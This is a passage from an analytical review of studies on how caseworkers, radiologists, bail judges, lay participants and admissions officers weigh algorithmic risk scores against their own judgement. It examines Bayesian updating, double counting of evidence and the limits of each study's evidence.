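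Staff's response to scores that were too high was less clear. Except in the highest range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families correctly given the same scores. They may have found exaggerated risk harder to recognise, or recognised it and investigated anyway.

### Teams randomly given access to a score

Hospital records are a better measure of harm because they include children whose families nobody visited. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) used them in a randomised experiment involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20.

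The score predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The scale could be misleading, because the predicted chance of removal was below 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15, and 48 percent for a 20. The tool displayed these percentages, but staff seem to have discussed only the score.

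In the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the tool reduced hospital admissions involving an injury by 21 percent (p = 0.068), from an average of 0.166 per child to about 0.132. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The researchers combined six signs of possible maltreatment in the hospital records, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components moved in the same direction. This is reasonable evidence that the tool helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

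Staff didn't achieve this by following the score. Without the tool, they investigated families with high and low scores at about the same rate, and that hardly changed when they could see the scores. The total number of investigations didn't rise either. The tool made no recommendations, but investigating the families with the highest scores first would have led to very different choices.

Staff got better at choosing which families to investigate when the tool was available. The children they did not investigate had less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, although this result is only weakly significant. Investigators found an injury in about 11 percent of the children staff chose to investigate, up from about 6 percent without the tool.

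Staff had information that the score didn't reflect, including the new allegation, which could outweigh the score in either direction. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would have a low score, but state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history might have a high score, but staff shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

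Notes from the team discussions suggest how staff combined the two kinds of information. When the score was available, staff more often mentioned siblings or custody (by 4.1 percentage points, p = 0.059) and more often used words about time such as "new" and "prior" (by 4.3 points, p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved staff from piecing together the family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. The reduction in harm was concentrated among reports where the notes expressed uncertainty, which fits this explanation. But the notes vary in quality, and the researchers chose which words to count. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, reminded staff to consider the family's history.

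Without the tool, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median predicted risk than other children with similar risk. With the tool, they investigated both groups at similar rates. If the original gap came from a stereotype, the low scores may have helped to correct it. But the study included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The researchers found no sign that these children came to more harm as a result, though an increase could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

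The experiment randomised access to the tool, so it shows the benefit of adding a score to staff's judgement, not whether any particular override was right. Grimon and Mills also estimate that staff with the tool would do better than the algorithm alone. For legal and practical reasons they couldn't base any decisions on the score alone, so this estimate depends on more assumptions than the main result.

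### Morning and afternoon teams

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, where a technical limitation let teams see scores only in the morning. Reports weren't randomly assigned to morning or afternoon sessions, but the paper treats the time of day as quasi-random because the reasons a report went to one session or the other should have little to do with its risk. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so this isn't a fully independent evaluation.

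In the paper's fullest model, use of the tool was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower for low-risk reports. The reduction was nearly as large for medium-risk reports and smaller for high-risk ones. This suggests that staff were willing to let a low score reassure them. One would expect the opposite result if they mainly used scores to justify investigating more families.

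However, the evidence for this is weak. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced. But according to the limitations section, the researchers couldn't make this comparison because the timestamps were too unreliable to show which earlier reports went to which session. They therefore couldn't check whether the two kinds of team had made similar decisions before the tool was introduced.

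After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, and the mix of reports also differed. The main results compare reports by whether the team used the tool, which supervisors chose. Whether teams that used the tool investigated more or less often than those that didn't depends on the sample. Among 12,243 observations, they investigated more often, at 46 percent compared with 39 percent. Among the 6,845 observations in the main analysis, they investigated less often, by 6 percentage points before any adjustments.

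Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects faded over time even as use of the tool increased. They suggest that staff may have learned from the tool or stopped paying attention to it. As a possible remedy, they propose that agencies presume a high-scoring family needs an investigation unless the team gives a reason to override. They argue that the score predicts removals much better than staff's decisions do.

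Removal is a questionable test of those decisions. The tool's designers trained it to predict removals, while staff decide whether the new allegation justifies an investigation. If an investigation leads to help that keeps a family together, a good decision to investigate will look like a false alarm. Grimon and Mills judged decisions by hospital records instead and concluded that forcing staff to investigate high-scoring families probably wouldn't improve results.

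### Error, knowledge or caution

When staff investigate low-scoring families, outcomes can help show whether the staff know something that the score doesn't reflect or are mistaken. If they do know something, harm should be more common in these families than in the low-scoring families they leave alone. Outcomes are less useful for identifying caution, because staff may realise that a family is probably safe and still think a visit is worthwhile.

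The comparison has to allow for the effect of the investigation. If staff identify 20 dangerous homes and make them safe, later hospital records may suggest that their fears were unfounded. Injuries that investigators find on the first visit avoid this problem because they happened before anyone could help, but nobody looks for them in the families that staff leave alone. The Colorado experiment avoids both problems by comparing uninvestigated children in households where staff had the tool with uninvestigated children in households where they didn't. Random assignment made the two groups of households alike at the start, so if the uninvestigated children come to less harm when the tool is available, staff must have become better at recognising which families they could safely leave alone.

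Caution can justify harsh overrides more often at a child protection hotline than in a bail court. An investigation can be intrusive and frightening, but one that finds nothing usually harms a family much less than a needless stay in jail harms a defendant. This argument is weaker for the lawyers deciding about Jonas and Carlos, because taking a child from a safe home is itself a serious harm.

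## Measuring departures from Bayes' rule in radiologists and bail judges

Most of the studies described so far recorded people's decisions, which don't show how far a prediction changed their beliefs. Belief elicitation measures that change directly. Researchers ask a practitioner for a probability, show her the tool's prediction and ask again. If they know how reliable the prediction is, they can calculate how far Bayes' rule would have moved her estimate and compare that with how far it actually moved.

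Suppose a low score should halve the odds and lower a judge's estimate of a defendant's risk from 30 to 18 percent, but she lowers it only to 25 percent. She has multiplied the odds by 0.78 instead of 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, that is 36 percent of the required change. A high starting estimate can't explain the shortfall, because the calculation begins with her own first estimate. But she could have doubted the tool, or discounted the score because it reflected information she had already considered, so researchers also need to know what she believed about the tool and what she had read.

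### Radiologists with and without an AI prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. They first released the paper in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version. The trial ran from January to May 2022, according to its registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), so the results don't show how accurate current image-reading systems are.

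The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several conditions. It uses only the image, whereas radiologists normally also see the patient's history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The experimenters randomly varied whether a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's prediction, with the patient's history, or with both. For each condition, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that the patient had it and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

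Asking for a first estimate can distort the second, because people may be reluctant to change a number they have just committed to. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in three ways. In the largest group, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, all in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases with every combination of information, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it. The two-week gap seems to have been long enough, since AI predictions seen in one session had no visible influence on the radiologists' unaided answers in later ones.

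The researchers also needed to know which patients had each condition. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and hospitals investigate further mainly when a radiologist suspects something, which creates a selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to read every X-ray along with the patient's history, and counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50 percent. This gives every patient a label, but "accuracy" in this study means agreement with the panel. The results were similar when the researchers dropped the ambiguous cases or lowered the cutoff to 30 percent.

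By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18 percent, but didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4 percent, which shows that they had useful private information.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI put the probability of a condition below 20 percent, radiologists who saw the prediction were more accurate than those who didn't. When the AI was unsure, seeing its prediction made them less accurate. A prediction below 20 percent is the closest thing in this experiment to a low risk score. Such predictions did reassure the radiologists, but not enough, because in these cases the AI alone was still more accurate than radiologists who had seen its prediction.

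Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. This result is harder to interpret because some people who give an extreme answer the first time will give a less extreme one the second time, whether or not they see a prediction. That alone could make confident radiologists look worse with the AI.

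### Too little weight, and the same X-ray counted twice

To measure the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula that the economist David Grether developed in the 1980s and 1990s:

log(odds after the prediction) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The weight *b* measures how strongly a radiologist responds to the AI, and *d* measures how strongly she relies on her own reading. Under Bayes' rule, both equal 1, provided the likelihood ratio includes only the information that the prediction adds to her reading. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own judgement.

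A likelihood ratio that allows for overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's is hard to calculate because nobody can observe exactly what she saw in the image. The researchers used her unaided probabilities as a stand-in. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely the panel was to find the condition, given those probabilities and the AI's predictions. They then fitted the formula under three assumptions about how radiologists treat the AI's prediction, using only the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without it.

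| How radiologists treat the prediction | *b* | *d* | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for overlap on the condition in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allowing for overlap across all conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight under every assumption, though the size of the error depends on which assumption is right. With the weights in the top row, a radiologist who starts at a probability of 30 percent and sees a prediction that should divide the odds by ten would end at about 21 percent, whereas Bayes' rule gives 4 percent. If her threshold for follow-up is 10 percent, she will call back a patient she should have sent home, the medical equivalent of a harsh override.

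These weights don't show that she reasoned badly, because she may have doubted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists misapplied Bayes' rule or applied it to a mistaken belief about the tool. The radiologists had little obvious reason for doubt, since they had read about the AI's performance and studied 50 examples of its predictions. Only 16 percent called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards, but the others could still have underestimated its accuracy.

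The top row also fits the data far better than the other two, which suggests that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen. Doing so double counts evidence, because they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

Double counting can make someone revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a lung condition. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch and puts the probability at 50 percent, and then the AI gives 30 percent. That is three times the average patient's risk, so if she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, to 59 percent with the estimated weights. But the AI's prediction is presumably based on the same patch and gives it less weight than she did. Unless the patient's history gives her another reason for concern, she should lower her estimate towards 30 percent.

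The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they gave higher probabilities with it than without it, whereas an ideal reasoner with the same information would have given lower ones. Underweighting alone can't produce that result, because someone who only underreacts still adjusts in the right direction. Adjusting in the wrong direction also explains why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm.

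Another possible explanation is that radiologists, fearing a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, raise their estimates when the AI's is higher but never lower them. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of this in which a radiologist reports the higher of her own probability and the AI's. It fitted worse than their preferred model and can't explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability.

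The evidence for double counting is less direct than the evidence that the AI failed to help. It comes from a comparison of models that the researchers hadn't registered in advance. The comparison also assumes that the radiologists' unaided probabilities capture everything in their reading that overlaps with the AI's. If a radiologist noticed something that none of her answers reflect, the revision that the calculation treats as correct may be wrong for her.

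Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that hospitals would do best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, hospitals should instead show them the prediction in most of the cases they handle, at least when missing a diagnosis does serious harm. These results are averages, and 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI.

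### Bail decisions that no threshold can explain

New York's bail judges weren't asked to estimate probabilities, so researchers have to infer the judges' mistakes from their release decisions. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that looks for decisions a judge with accurate beliefs couldn't have made, whatever her values and whatever information she had that isn't in the records.

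A judge with accurate beliefs releases people whose risk of missing court is below her threshold and detains people whose risk is above it. Private information affects which defendants fall on each side of the threshold, but it doesn't change this rule. Suppose 45 percent of the defendants she releases despite risky-looking records miss court. Her threshold must then be at least 45 percent. Suppose also that at most 30 percent of the defendants she detains despite safe-looking records would have missed court. Her threshold must then be no higher than 30 percent. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so she must have misjudged the risk of one group or both.

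This argument requires an assumption about her values. She may have a different threshold for young defendants, whom she prefers not to jail. If she could have a different threshold for every combination of facts in the file, any set of decisions could be correct by her own standards, and no test could detect a mistake. Rambachan therefore assumes that only certain facts, such as age or race, can affect how much she minds each kind of error. Everything else, such as a history of missed hearings, can affect only her prediction. He then compares released and detained defendants who are alike in the facts that may affect her values.

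The assumption could fail. Suppose a defendant has small children, which the records don't show. The children may make him more likely to miss a hearing and also make the judge more reluctant to jail him. She would then knowingly release a risky person, and the test could count the release as a prediction mistake.

Rambachan, like Angelova and colleagues, uses the near-random assignment of judges to cases, here to put an upper limit on the figure for detained defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 20 of those miss court. Even if all 10 detained defendants would also have missed court, the total can't exceed 30. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 miss court. At most 18 of the 30 she detained, or 60 percent, would have missed court. This method gives only a maximum, but unlike the line that Angelova and colleagues extended, it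 needs no assumption about how misconduct changes as judges release more people.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, at least 5,000 each. A machine-learning model, trained on defendants whom other judges had released, sorted defendants into ten groups by their risk of missing court. At least five of the 25 judges failed the test. The researchers report that their findings held under several assumptions about the judges' values, with thresholds that were the same for all defendants or that varied by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony.

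The other judges may also have made mistakes. Rambachan's test flags a judge only if no assumptions about her values, her private information and the people she detained could justify her decisions. A judge can therefore pass the test and still do worse than an algorithm. That helps to explain why the share is so much lower than the 90 percent of judges who did worse than the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues, which also covered a different city.

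The judges who failed had underreacted to the facts in the record, treating defendants with very low and very high predicted risk too much alike. A judge with this tendency will detain too many low-risk defendants and release too many high-risk ones, so if a tool made recommendations, she would override it both harshly and leniently. The study doesn't show how judges respond to a displayed score, because the researchers calculated the predictions after the judges had made their decisions.

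The test also cannot detect one form of recall bias. If a frightening case makes a judge overestimate everybody's risk in the same way, she will still rank defendants correctly, and her decisions will look like those of an accurate judge with a lower threshold for jailing people. She could pass the test while jailing many people because of that one case.

Rambachan also simulated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. He measured results as a combination of missed hearings and detentions. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about unobserved outcomes, letting the algorithm decide only the cases at the two extremes of predicted risk never made results worse and improved them by up to 20 percent. Letting it decide every case could make them up to 25 percent worse, depending on the weight given to missed hearings and to detentions. One possible reason is that even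 these judges knew something useful about defendants in the middle of the risk range.

### Lay participants who didn't rely more on better predictions

A Bayesian gives more weight to a more accurate tool. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether lay people do the same. Green and Chen recruited 1,156 crowdworkers to predict whether released defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on loans. Each participant read 40 descriptions of real people and gave a probability in steps of 10 percent. One group in each setting worked unaided. The others saw a risk score presented in one of five ways, such as with an explanation or only after they had given a first estimate.

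Green and Chen measured reliance by comparing each participant's answer with an unaided estimate of the same case. If the unaided estimate is 50 percent, the tool predicts 30 percent and the participant answers 40 percent, she has moved halfway toward the tool's prediction, so its influence is 0.5. They then checked whether influence was greater for predictions that turned out to be more accurate. This was true in only one of the ten combinations of display and setting, in which loan predictions came with explanations. Six combinations showed no clear relationship, and in the other three, all pretrial, participants relied more on the tool when it was less accurate.

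Green and Chen conclude that people can't adjust their reliance to a tool's performance, but their measure makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. All participants in a setting used the same tool, so its general reliability never varied. Only the gap between each predicted probability and the actual outcome did. If a tool correctly gives a hundred defendants a 10 percent risk, about ten will miss court or be rearrested, and the tool will score badly on those ten. A participant who trusted it equally for all hundred made no mistake unless she had some way to identify the ten. A better test would give some participants a tool they know is good and others a tool they know is poor.

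The participants' opinions of the tool are also inconclusive. They didn't rate it more highly when it had done better on their 40 cases, but only one of the five groups learned the outcomes, and much of the difference in the tool's performance between sets of 40 cases was due to luck.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about race. When participants saw the score without first giving their own estimate, a score above the average unaided estimate had an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. This looks like selective adherence to advice that fits a stereotype, which confirmation bias could explain. Among participants who gave their own estimate first, the gap was only 0.07.

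In the pretrial setting, participants who committed to a first estimate before seeing the tool's prediction made the most accurate final predictions of any group of participants, although one might expect them to ignore the tool. They averaged 0.782, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with 0.774 for participants who saw the prediction immediately and 0.803 for the tool itself. Asking for a first estimate seems to have made them use the score a little better. An experiment that asks for one may therefore understate the errors of practitioners who receive a score and are never asked what they thought beforehand.

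### Admissions officers shown one of two scores

Risk scores are partly arbitrary, because two equally good models can give the same person different scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects admissions decisions at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw one score from 1 to 10 and didn't know which of two models it came from. Despite the paper's title, they saw no measure of uncertainty.

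The models differed only in which years of past applications they were trained on. They were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about 1.5 points across all applicants. The researchers randomly chose which score to display for each applicant. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21).

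Lee and colleagues describe this as little evidence that the choice of score mattered, and note that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants, so a one-point effect would raise a typical applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The study therefore doesn't exclude an effect that applicants would care about.

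The officers would often have been right to ignore the difference between the two scores. They could read the application information that the models used, and they also had recommendation letters that the models lacked. The models predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, based on its past decisions. An admissions officer has no strong reason to defer to a forecast of what her office usually does. A judge has more reason to defer to a forecast of whether a defendant will come to court, because she doesn't control whether he does.

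The officers may therefore have avoided the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice, or they may have ignored the scores. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish officers who ignored the score from officers who took it seriously but discounted small differences. Asking officers to estimate each applicant's merit before and after seeing the score would have helped. But because admissions decisions have no correct answer, this still couldn't have shown how much the officers should have revised their estimates.

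### From a measured error to its cause

Stated probabilities are useful evidence about decisions only if people act on them, and the radiologists largely did. Like their probabilities, their recommendations for treatment or follow-up improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. On average, they behaved as if a missed condition was about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies recommending treatment or follow-up when the probability is above about 33 percent. But these were past patients, and no radiologist could be sued over an answer. A bail judge who fears bad publicity has more reason to depart from her own estimate.

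An experiment's design can also change the probabilities people report. When Green and Chen told some participants the outcome after every case, many of them began answering 0 or 100 percent. In the pretrial setting, the share who matched the tool's prediction fell from 43 percent on the first case to an average of 26 percent on later cases. One case could hardly have made them that certain about defendants, so they had probably started treating the task as guessing yes or no, although the payments rewarded honest probabilities.

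Even an accurate measurement of how far someone departs from Bayes' rule doesn't identify the bias. Recall bias and confirmation bias affect different terms in Grether's formula. A judge who has just heard about a murder may make too high a first estimate and then respond correctly to the score. Her *b* would be 1, and a study of how she updates would miss her error. Confirmation bias would appear in *b*, but only as a lower value for predictions that conflict with her first estimate than for those that agree with it.

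The main model of the radiologists has a single *b* for both congruent and conflicting predictions. A value of 0.26 could mean that they discounted every prediction equally, as people with algorithm aversion would, or that they accepted congruent predictions and dismissed conflicting ones. The researchers also didn't vary which patients the radiologists had seen before the experiment, so they couldn't tell whether a recent missed diagnosis had raised anyone's first estimate. Rambachan likewise doesn't attribute the judges' underreaction to risk to any one cause. His test allows for several, including inattention to parts of the record and misleading mental shortcuts.
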